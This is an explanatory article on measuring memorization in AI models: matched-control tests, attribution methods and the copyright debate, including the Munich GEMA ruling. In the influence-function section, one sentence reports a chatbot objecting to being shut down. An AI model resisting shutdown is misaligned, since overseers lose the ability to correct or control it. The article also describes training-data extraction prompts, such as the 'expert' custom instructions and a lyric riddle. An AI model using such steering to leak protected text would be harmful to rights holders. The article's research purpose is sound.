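1. Collect N matched controls, which are passages from outside the training data with the same source, format and length as the passage in question (the candidate).
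2. Fix the model, the way of prompting, the way of decoding and the acceptable false-positive rate α before looking at any results.
3. Score every control and the candidate in the same way, for instance by the probability of the exact continuation.
4. Calculate the candidate's p-value and claim memorization only if it is no greater than α.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

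Suppose the three highest scores among 19 controls are 0.02, 0.004 and 0.0007, and the acceptable false-positive rate is 10%. A candidate with a score of 0.01 has one control above it, so its p-value is 2/20, or 10%, and it passes. A candidate with a score of 0.003 has two controls above it, so its p-value is 3/20, or 15%, and the test is inconclusive.

This *conformal test* does not depend on a theory of language. If the candidate were another passage from outside the training data, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first or second 2 times in 20.

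The same rule gives a threshold. The candidate must score strictly higher than the K-th highest control, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down to a whole number. In the example K is 2, so the threshold is 0.004. With 19 controls, no p-value can be lower than 1/20, and a false-positive rate of 1% would take at least 99 controls. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 for most of their tests. With α at 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, and the certified false-positive rate is 5/5,001, just under 0.1%.

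The certificate limits only how often the procedure wrongly claims that a passage from outside the training data is memorized, averaged over possible sets of controls. For a particular set of 5,000 controls, the true rate could be somewhat higher, though with 95% confidence it is at most 0.18%. The certificate does not give the probability that a given claim is wrong. Someone who tests 5,000 passages from outside the training data should expect about five false claims.

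The false-positive rate is also an average over different kinds of passages. Suppose one passage in 5,000 is a numbered list that any model can continue. Every such list could pass the test, and the overall false-positive rate would still be only 0.02%. To judge a particular list, an investigator needs other lists as controls.

### "Repeat after me"

Comparing training passages with other passages matters most when the prompt contains the answer. In the "repeat after me" test described earlier, OLMo 2 32B Instruct reproduced 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the others. Someone who tested only the training passages might have reported that the model had memorized 70% of them.

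The matched comparison prevents this mistake. Each passage scores 1 if the model repeats it exactly and 0 if it doesn't. About 2,118 of the 3,000 controls score 1, so a training passage that also scores 1 has a p-value of 2,119/3,001, or about 0.71. The test therefore provides no evidence that the model memorized any of the passages.

Reaching this result does not require examining an induction head. Copying from the prompt raises the scores of both the candidate and the controls, so it also raises the threshold. The same applies to guessing, provided that the controls are as predictable as the candidate. Only something that raises the candidate's score more than the controls' scores, such as having trained on the text, can push the candidate over the threshold.

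"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021), the first major extraction study of language models, noted that a prompt can make a model output text it has not memorized. The study used only short prompts to avoid this, but acknowledged that small changes to its definition of extraction would not remove every such case. Matched controls make it unnecessary to ban any prompt, because a prompt that works equally well on unseen text provides no evidence of memorization.

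The same thing happens with less obvious prompts. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed that a model has memorized a text if an automatic search can find a prompt that is shorter than the text and makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, with a slightly relaxed measure of success, and found a 14-token prompt for Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing all the shots you don't take. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but finding a shorter prompt for it doesn't show that, because the search also worked on a remark the model could not have memorized.

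A text that fails the matched comparison, such as the pasted chorus, may still be in the weights. To find out, an investigator has to remove the chorus from the prompt and supply only the lines before it.

### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues also applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. In each case the prompt was 50 tokens long, and they tried continuations of 10 and 50 tokens:

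| | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages that greedy decoding reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of unseen passages. A study without controls would have counted the full 7.54% as memorized. Roughly a quarter of that apparent extraction rate can be explained without memorization, though the comparison can't identify which individual matches were guesses.

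The model reproduces longer continuations far less often, but the test detects more memorization with them. A 10-token continuation counts as evidence of memorization only if the model is nearly certain to produce it, because many ordinary phrases are also nearly certain. A 50-token continuation counts at a probability of about 1 in 112,000, because almost no unseen passage of that length is that likely.

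The controls also help test whether larger models reproduce more training text because they memorize more or because they are better at predicting text in general. Carlini describes an earlier experiment that compared larger models with models trained on other data, whose rate of reproducing the same text did not rise with size. Cooper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with matched passages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, and sampling from the whole vocabulary, the share of passages memorized after subtracting false positives was 7.6% for the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 9.1% for the one with 13 billion and 11.4% for the one with 32 billion. Better general prediction would have raised the control scores as well, so it doesn't explain this increase.

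### Whole books and impossible odds

The conformal test doesn't apply to a single book because the book's overlapping passages are not independent samples from a larger population, so there is no false-positive rate to certify. Cooper and colleagues paired four books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. For each pair, they took the probability of the highest-scoring passage in the newer book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used the result as the threshold for the older book.

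First they had to remove quotations from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen. Leaving those lines in would have set the threshold far too high. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
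|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | – |

Each threshold depends on one passage in one control book, so a different control book could have given a different number. This probably matters little for the first three books, because most of what passes the threshold passes it by a wide margin (last column). By contrast, the scores for *Killer Instinct* look the same as those of its unseen partner, even though the model trained on it.

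No one will ever sample passages this improbable. For a passage with probability 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing it once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Within a more realistic 100,000 attempts, sampling would reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% allowing for small differences. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage *extractably memorized* only if it passes the matched threshold and someone could obtain it in a realistic number of attempts. Most of what the model memorized from *The Da Vinci Code* passes the threshold but would take too many attempts to obtain.

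How much text can be extracted depends on the decoding method. Beam search recovered passages, covering about 2% of the book, that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts.

### When there is no good control

The approach depends on finding text that the model was not trained on but that is like the candidate in every other way. For famous works this may be impossible. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large training set, and there will be no new ones by him. An investigator could use modern detective stories instead, but a high score might then partly reflect a difference in style. Cooper and colleagues accept looser comparisons like this as long as researchers report them clearly.

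Controls can go wrong in two main ways, which have opposite effects. If some controls were in the training data, they raise the threshold and hide real memorization. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text, and removing them raised the estimated share of memorized 50-token continuations from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the test labels too many passages as memorized. Wikipedia entries from 2024 might have this problem, because they can contain names and events that earlier text would not help a model predict. When a commercial model's training data is secret, even finding passages that were certainly not in it can be difficult, although publication dates help.

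As with *Sandman Slim*, failing to extract a text does not show that it is absent from the weights. Cooper and colleagues found that coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Testing only the shorter prompts would have missed most of what the model had stored, and longer or different prompts might reveal more.

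A successful test shows that the weights contain information about a text, but not how the model used it. The score combines all 50 tokens into one number, so a passage can pass the test whether the model retrieved every word or only some of them, as it did with the opening sentence of *Harry Potter*.

The test also doesn't identify which copy the model learned from. Cooper and colleagues count a near-duplicate in the training data as the same text. This is also their answer to Liu and colleagues, who found that models can complete passages deleted from their training data. Counting near-duplicates makes sense for deciding whether a model has memorized some wording. But Phi 4 reproduced the Bible verses in *We Were Eight Years in Power* without having trained on the book, and a test of those verses alone would have given the same result if the book had been in its training data.

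## Attribution as evidence of memorization

An extraction test can show that a model's weights contain information about a text, but not which training documents supplied it. Attribution methods start from an output and work back to the training data, so they need access to that data. They answer three different questions:

- Which training documents contain the same words as the output?
- Which training examples made the output more likely?
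- What would the model have done if it had never trained on a given example?

The training examples that match a model's output can differ from those whose removal would change it. A search for the Gettysburg Address finds every copy in the training data, but removing any one of them would barely change the model's output.

### Finding matching text

OLMoTrace is a public tool that highlights phrases in an OLMo model's answers and shows where they occur in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches the data behind OLMo 2 32B Instruct, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. If a phrase isn't in the data, the passages that share the longest opening with it are right next to where it would go in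 the list, so one lookup finds the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer.

For each answer, the tool goes through five steps:

1. It finds the longest spans that occur word for word in the training data. A span cannot run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps about one span for every twenty tokens of the answer.
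3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

A match doesn't show that the document influenced the answer, and the developers warn users not to read it that way. In one of their examples, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", which the tool found in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, but anyone could come up with that phrase. In another, the model wrote out the arithmetic for the number of ways to choose four things from ten, and the same line was in its training data. The model could have recited the line or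 worked it out. The tool would also find a match for a famous sentence that the model had just copied from the user's prompt.

The lack of a match doesn't rule out recitation either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so excerpts longer than about 15 tokens broke into short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first. An exact recitation can also be hard to trace if the text is popular, because OLMoTrace splits a recited page into sentences and may randomly choose a different ten documents for each one.

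### Estimating influence

Influence functions estimate how much the model's loss on some output would change if one example had been missing from the training data. The formula is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example and q is the query, the output under investigation. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes with each weight, and so how strongly z affects the weight updates during training. H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H converts this effect into a shift in the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. ∇L(q) then converts that shift into a change in the loss on q, and dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in that loss from removing z.

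For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which it always predicts, and its loss is the squared error. The training data consists of eight zeros and two fives, so the best θ is their average, 1. The query is another five, on which the loss is (1 − 5)² = 16.

- The gradient for one of the training fives is 2 × (1 − 5) = −8.
- The gradient for the query is also −8.
- The curvature H is 2.

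The influence is (−8) × ½ × (−8) = 32, and dividing by ten examples gives a predicted rise in loss of 3.2. Removing one five and retraining moves θ to 5/9 and raises the loss by 3.75. The estimate is a little low because the formula treats both the shift in θ and the change in loss as linear. For a training zero, the same calculation gives −0.8, a predicted fall in loss, because removing a zero would move θ closer to 5.

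The formula is reliable only if training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that large neural networks usually stop training before reaching such a minimum, and that their loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual fixes make the formula computable but change what it estimates.

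### Scaling up to large models

A large model's full Hessian is too big to compute. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation, to scale influence functions to 52 billion parameters. To make this feasible, the researchers considered only the MLP layers and searched only a fraction of the training data. They acknowledged that influence functions had been a poor match for actual retraining in neural networks. Their method instead estimates how the weights would shift if the model stayed close to its trained state.

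EK-FAC has to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of queries. *TRAK* (2023) and TrackStar, a later method, compute each example's gradient once, compress it and store it. They compress it by multiplying it by a random matrix, which shortens it while roughly preserving the products between gradients that the formula needs. TrackStar applies a separate random matrix to each side of a layer's gradient, which takes much less memory than one large matrix. Both methods then replace H with

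GᵀG + λI

where each row of G is the compressed gradient of one training example, and λ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compared several of these methods by retraining GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on many random subsets of its training data. For each subset, they added up the scores of its examples to predict how well the retrained model would do on a query. The rank correlation between predictions and results is 1 for a perfect method and around 0 for a useless one. LoGRA is a close relative of TrackStar, and LoRIF compresses the stored gradients further by writing each one as the product of two thin matrices. The table shows each method's best result:

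| Method | Correlation with retraining | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 5 minutes |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 4 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 4 minutes |
| Product of gradients, without H | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 3 minutes |

Even the best method predicts the results of retraining only moderately well. The last row shows that most of this accuracy depends on the curvature. The team also removed single examples from a set of 1,024 and retrained with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

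The researchers also applied LoRIF to models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, where repeated retraining would take too much compute. Instead, they trained each model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples, which made the output more likely. This shows that training on those examples can make the output more likely, but not that the model originally learned the output from them.

### Whether the scores survive retraining

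Some retraining tests have been encouraging. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, such as by changing Italy to Canada, then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each one. After retraining, the models repeated the false facts less often than when simpler methods chose the removals. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. According to a summary by Sindlinger and colleagues, removing high-scoring sentences harmed the models' grammar more than removing the same number at random. The paper cautions that the scores may not predict the size of the effect.

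Sindlinger and colleagues set a harder test for attribution methods. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, one on a full text collection and one on the same collection without any sentence that contained a certain grammatical feature or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If only the first model learned the feature or fact, it must have done so from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

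For sentences with "there is" or "there are", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the right feature. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although BM25 found these perfectly by matching words. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. With K-FAC on a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two halves.

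This isn't entirely due to the scores. Removing the sentences that support the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model could get many of the answers without them. Sindlinger and colleagues scored the methods only on facts that the model lost, but even for those facts, a sentence about Warsaw alone might have helped.

Yu, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) by inventing the facts. They trained Qwen3.5 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value, so no other text could have taught the model these values. They varied the number of documents about each function from 1 to 50, each worded differently, and measured what share of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top. As the number of documents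 grew, TRAK's share fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's from 70% to 45%. When they added irrelevant documents that resembled the queries, TRAK found almost none of the relevant ones.

Gradients are part of the explanation. Training normally minimizes −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, and the gradient of this loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. Once the model predicts a token with a probability of 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be under an alternative loss, −log(p / (1 − p)). Training on a memorized passage pushes its tokens' probabilities close to 1, so the usual loss gives very little weight to the tokens that the model has stored.

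Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and tested it by retraining on an existing set of factual questions. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% under the usual loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% when they also counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. So at least some of the earlier failures came from the choice of loss rather than the idea of influence.

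Random variation in training makes all these tests harder. Changing the starting weights can alter a model more than removing a particular training example does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) compared individual runs of a small network and found almost no correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing single examples. Averaging over many runs made the effects visible, and the predictions matched them.

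### Training without the example

*Counterfactual memorization* puts that averaging into the definition:

mem(x) = average loss on x of models trained without x − average loss on x of models trained with x

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes memorization as an example's influence on itself. This influence tends to be highest for unusual or mislabelled examples, which a model could not have predicted without training on them.

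Directly measuring a training passage's effect on a model takes many training runs, which few researchers can afford. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 copies of a 124-million-parameter model and inserted a 194-token passage once, at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a given passage had an average loss on it about 0.04 lower than models that had seen a different one. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

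That fits Eichin and colleagues' finding that later updates overwrite some memorized passages, but the evidence is stronger for one of the two passages Speck and Shepard tested. The final measurement for that passage would have detected an effect of 0.025, while the one for the other passage could detect only effects of at least 0.079, nearly twice the size of the original effect. Speck and Shepard also inserted both passages very early in training, so a passage that a model sees near the end might leave a clearer trace.

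An approach that takes less compute is to compare two existing versions of a model. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) does this with OLMo 3 32B. The target is a version that had finished a late stage of training, and the reference is a checkpoint from before that stage. This method compares two models on the same text, unlike a matched control, which compares different texts on one model.

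The researchers selected 5,000 Python functions from the late-stage data, choosing ones with logic that a programmer might want to protect. They gave both models the opening line of each function and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code. The target completed 1.6% of the functions nearly word for word, and the reference completed 1.2%. The researchers counted 0.5% as counterfactually memorized because the target reproduced them and the reference did not. This figure need not equal the difference between the two completion rates, since the researchers compared the models one function at a time. Without the reference, an auditor would have counted about 80 functions as memorized instead of about 25.

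The other matches may also be memorized rather than guessed, because the reference had already trained on a huge amount of code that could have included near-copies of the same functions. The comparison measures only what the late stage added, not everything the target had memorized.

### Code with the same behaviour

Two programs can do the same thing without sharing much text. *Functional memorization* means that a model reproduces the behaviour of a function from its training data in different code. To detect it, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues had an AI coding agent write ten sets of inputs for each function, run both the original and the model's version, and compare the results. A function counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

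- The target's version behaved the same way on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its text was not close to the original.
- The reference's version did not pass the same test of behaviour.

In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model reproduced its logic in completely restructured code that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs. The reference model wrote a function that never gave the right result. Arbitrary values like these are good evidence of memorization because nobody could work them out from the function's name.

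For OLMo 3 32B, between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, depending on the programming language and dataset. Across all four models in the study, the range was 0.3% to 3.4%. A search for similar text would have missed over 90% of the functions that the behavioural test found. Two-thirds of the functions that a text comparison flagged did not behave like the originals, often because the shared text was boilerplate.

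It is less clear that the model learned these functions from the particular examples in the test. When it reproduced a Python function's behaviour but not its text, the late-stage data contained an average of 83 other functions with a similar purpose but different text, compared with about 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. The model may have learned the logic from many versions, which is closer to recombination than to recitation. The late stage could also have improved the model's programming in general. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues tried to limit this effect by leaving out descriptions of what each function should do, but they acknowledge that some of the apparent memorization could be generalization.

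### Sources of a generated image

In an ideal diffusion model, the denoiser outputs a weighted average of the training pictures. As the noise falls, one picture's weight approaches 1 and the output becomes a copy of that picture. Copying therefore goes together with influence concentrated on one training picture.

This connection fails when the training data contains duplicates. Suppose it contains 100 identical files of a photograph. All are equally close to the noisy picture, so they split the weight equally at 0.01 each. The output is still an exact copy, although no file contributed more than 1%.

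For trained networks, the evidence is less direct. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that models tend to copy training images that have few similar neighbours and blend those that have many. This suggests that a near copy of a unique picture depends mainly on that picture, though the study doesn't measure influence. But Webster found the known copies from Stable Diffusion by starting with the most duplicated images in the training set, so the influence on each of those copies is probably spread over the duplicates.

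The definition of copying that Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed can also miss copies of duplicated images, because it compares the model's output with the real distribution. If a photograph is common on the web, a model can reproduce it as often as it appears there without meeting the definition. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the curvature of the loss, averaged over many images, was a good indicator of how much a model had memorized overall, but that curvature at a single image was a poor guide to whether the model had memorized that image more than another. The paper therefore proposes a version of counterfactual memorization for individual images.

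### One source or many

If concentrated influence marked copying and diffuse influence marked generation, an investigator could classify an output from the shape of its influence scores alone. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They used 1,500 question-and-answer records, of which 1,000 were unique and 500 formed 100 groups of five near-duplicates whose answers differed by only a word or so. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of the records. Comparing models trained with and without each record let them measure its effect on every other record without an influence formula.

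| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the record on itself | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the original (BLEU) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The concentration test ranks the two kinds of record in the wrong order. Influence was highly concentrated for the unique records and much less so for those with near-duplicates, but the model's answers to questions about the records with near-duplicates were about five times as similar to the originals. The model could barely reproduce the unique records. Training on one made its answer more probable, but usually not probable enough for the model to produce it.

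When the training data contains many copies of a text, removing one of them barely changes the model's output. Suppose a model learns only how often each word follows a phrase. In its training data, 99 documents continue the phrase with "people" and one continues it with "nation", so "people" has a probability of 99%. Removing one of the 99 documents lowers this to 98.99%. Adding up the 99 separate effects on the loss would predict a fall to about 98%, but removing all 99 documents lowers the probability to zero. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that, in general, removing an example takes away only the information that no other example contains.

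Influence functions have a related weakness because they score a group by adding up its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sum underestimates the effect of removing a group of similar examples. Even in the example with two fives, the scores add up to 6.4, but removing both fives raises the loss by 9. The paper adds a correction for each pair of examples that affect the output in similar ways. The corrected scores matched the results of retraining more closely on models ranging from simple classifiers to a small image network, but the paper does not test them on the recitation of duplicated text.

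An investigator could instead group the copies first and treat each group as one source. In one example from Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, the five largest influences on a record came from the record itself and its four near-duplicates, so together they would clearly stand out. Evenly shared influence can also reveal duplicates. The team trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and looked for pictures whose two largest influences were almost equal. In the closest case, a picture's influence on itself was 0.6680, and the influence of a near-duplicate was 0.6681.

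Grouping copies requires finding them, and the methods differ in how well they do this. Influence scores identified copies of the Gettysburg Address, but in Yu and colleagues' tests they missed many reworded documents. Grouping also requires a rule for what counts as a copy, and the deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed how much the result can depend on that rule.

Even after grouping, concentrated influence doesn't necessarily mean the model copied words. When Yu and colleagues used a single document to teach a model about an invented function, the model's answers depended on that document. But the questions used new wording and the answer was one token, so the model had taken a fact from the document without reproducing any of its sentences.

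Diffuse influence is just as ambiguous. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that influence on typical model outputs was spread over many training sequences, and concluded that such outputs do not come from memorizing a handful of them. But the influence on a passage with thousands of copies would also be spread out. Telling the two cases apart requires reading the highest-ranked sequences. When a chatbot in that study objected to being shut down, the top sequences for the largest model included a scene with a spaceship's computer and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. They shared a theme of survival with the chatbot's answer but very few of its words, whereas the top sequences for Lincoln's speech contained the speech.

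## What the evidence proves in an audit or a copyright case

If a chatbot displays a song lyric, a court can compare it with the original. It is harder to decide whether the model itself is a copy of the song, even when nobody is using it. Lemley and Cooper think the answer may determine whether many language models are legal. If the weights are a copy, a company reproduces the song whenever it installs the model on a new server, even if it filters the chatbot's answers.

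### The argument that a model is a copy

The argument has four premises:

1. The model outputs an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of a protected work.
2. Neither the prompt nor the predictability of the text explains the match.
3. The weights therefore encode the work.
4. An encoding from which someone can recover a work is a copy in law.

If all four hold, the model is a copy of that particular work, regardless of the rest of its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann defend this conclusion under both US and European law. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) reject it in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, at least on the evidence from extraction studies so far.

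Disputes about the output mostly concern which parts of a work the law protects. US courts set aside facts, ideas and standard elements before they compare the rest. Haviv and colleagues explain that a plain product photograph has "thin" protection, so only a nearly identical picture infringes. A novel has "thick" protection, which can cover its characters and plot even if someone changes every word. Tests for verbatim copying can therefore flag a memorized phone number, which nobody owns, and miss a new picture of Super Mario that matches no training image. They suit a song lyric fairly well, because most of its value lies in the exact words.

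Haviv and colleagues' main technical objection is that extraction always relies on something the researcher already knows. The team that extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* prompted the model with other passages from the book. In a lawsuit against the maker of Stable Diffusion, the photo agency Getty Images got the model to draw the agency's watermark by using prompts worded like real Getty captions.

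Matched controls answer part of this objection. A prompt from a novel the model has never seen helps it just as much, so if the model cannot continue that novel, the help does not explain why it can continue *Gatsby*. But controls cannot settle whether a text counts as recoverable when only someone who already owns the book can start the recovery. That is a legal question under the fourth premise.

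The claim that the weights encode the work is less controversial than it sounds. Haviv and colleagues accept that a trained model encodes information about its training data, but deny that it stores the data as a database would. They compare extraction to experiments that use a brain scan to reconstruct what a person is looking at. The scan contains information about the picture, but the program that redraws it was trained on many other pictures and fills in whatever the scan leaves out. The comparison is a good reason to be cautious about blurry or partial matches. It is less convincing for a whole verse, because a program trained on German can fill in a missing article such as *der*, but not eight lines that were not in its training data. Matched controls measure how much a model can fill in from general knowledge.

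Most of the disagreement is about the law. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", including with the help of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model's weights meet this definition when the model has memorized the work. Haviv and colleagues reply that an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key contains as much information as the readable file but is arguably not a copy. A hard drive from which someone has deleted a file might not be a copy either, even if a specialist could still reconstruct the file. An ordinary PDF reader can open any PDF without knowing its contents, but no such reader exists for a model's weights.

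They also cite US cases in which courts required a deliberate act of copying. In one, the court held that the cable subscribers who pressed "record" made the copies, not Cablevision, which ran the recorder. These cases concern who made a copy, so they bear more on responsibility for a chatbot's answers than on whether the weights are a copy.

The encryption example is more relevant, but it fits a passage that a model would produce once in 10²¹ attempts, not a lyric that appears when a user types the song's title. Haviv and colleagues allow that a model can contain copies, and give the example of a nearest-neighbour model, which keeps its training examples and looks up the closest one.

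### How easily the work comes out

Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting that work is straightforward. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law, but not a good one, and they suggest changes to the law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits they discuss, including *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

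This test is narrower than Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization, which counts recovery by any means. The difference is large for some books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but random sampling would reproduce only a small part of it in a realistic number of attempts. The two approaches give the same result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which the same model could generate in full.

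A court that adopts the functional test will have to decide what "straightforward" means. If a passage has a probability of 10%, a user has a 95% chance of seeing it within 29 attempts. If the probability is 0.1%, that takes about 3,000 attempts, which is tedious for a person but easy for a script. Prompt length matters too. Far more of *Beloved* was extractable from the same Llama model with 800-token prompts than with 50-token ones, but a user would have to type in about two pages of the novel for the longer prompt.

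The functional test could also give different results for the same weights. A lyric might be easy to extract from the bare model but almost impossible to extract from a chatbot with a filter. If courts test the chatbot, the company can change the result without changing the model.

### Munich: nine song lyrics

GEMA, the German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine well-known German lyrics, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled mostly in GEMA's favour (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models 4 and 4o, and separately ordered it to stop reproducing them in the chatbot's answers.

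OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and individual verses, with web search off. The answers contained changes, but the court found the lyrics clearly recognizable and too long and complex to match by chance.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the answers. Some of GEMA's tests used custom versions of the chatbot, with instructions that described the chatbot as an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly. To show how easily a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a riddle of thirteen questions with one-word answers. One question asked for six times six, and another asked for the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany. Together, the answers formed a sentence made of two lines from the chorus of "Atemlos"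 and two from the chorus of "36 Grad", another of the nine songs.

The riddle's prompt clearly explains the match, since a model could answer every question without having seen either song. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA, because it took thirteen carefully chosen questions to produce those four short lines, while GEMA had needed little more than the titles. The expert instructions contained no lyrics either, so they could have made the chatbot more willing to answer but could not have supplied the words.

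The court did not describe any comparison with lyrics the models had never seen. This probably makes little difference for long passages, because a song's title gives almost no information about its second verse. It matters more for "36 Grad" and "Männer", where OpenAI argued that the chatbot had reproduced only fragments.

The court also named another way to detect memorization when the training data is unknown. An investigator can measure the model's certainty through entropy and perplexity, which are calculated from the probabilities it gives to each token. Certainty alone is poor evidence, because a model is just as certain about a multiplication table or text it is copying from the prompt.

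German courts define a reproduction as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. OpenAI argued that its models contained no identifiable record of the lyrics, and that word probabilities arise only when a model processes a prompt. The court considered it enough that the models could generate probable sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduced the lyrics. It compared the models to MP3 files, which discard part of a recording, and to JPEG files, which scatter a picture's information throughout the file. It left open how memorization works, because the answer would not change the result.

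The MP3 comparison supports the idea that a copy can be incomplete and encoded. The court also concluded that the models held the lyrics in full, which the comparison does not show. GEMA attributed the changes in the lyrics to random sampling, arguing that the models had stored the exact words. Token probabilities could test this. If the correct word was usually more likely than the wrong one the chatbot displayed, GEMA was right about the cause. If the wrong word was more likely, the model had learned an imperfect version.

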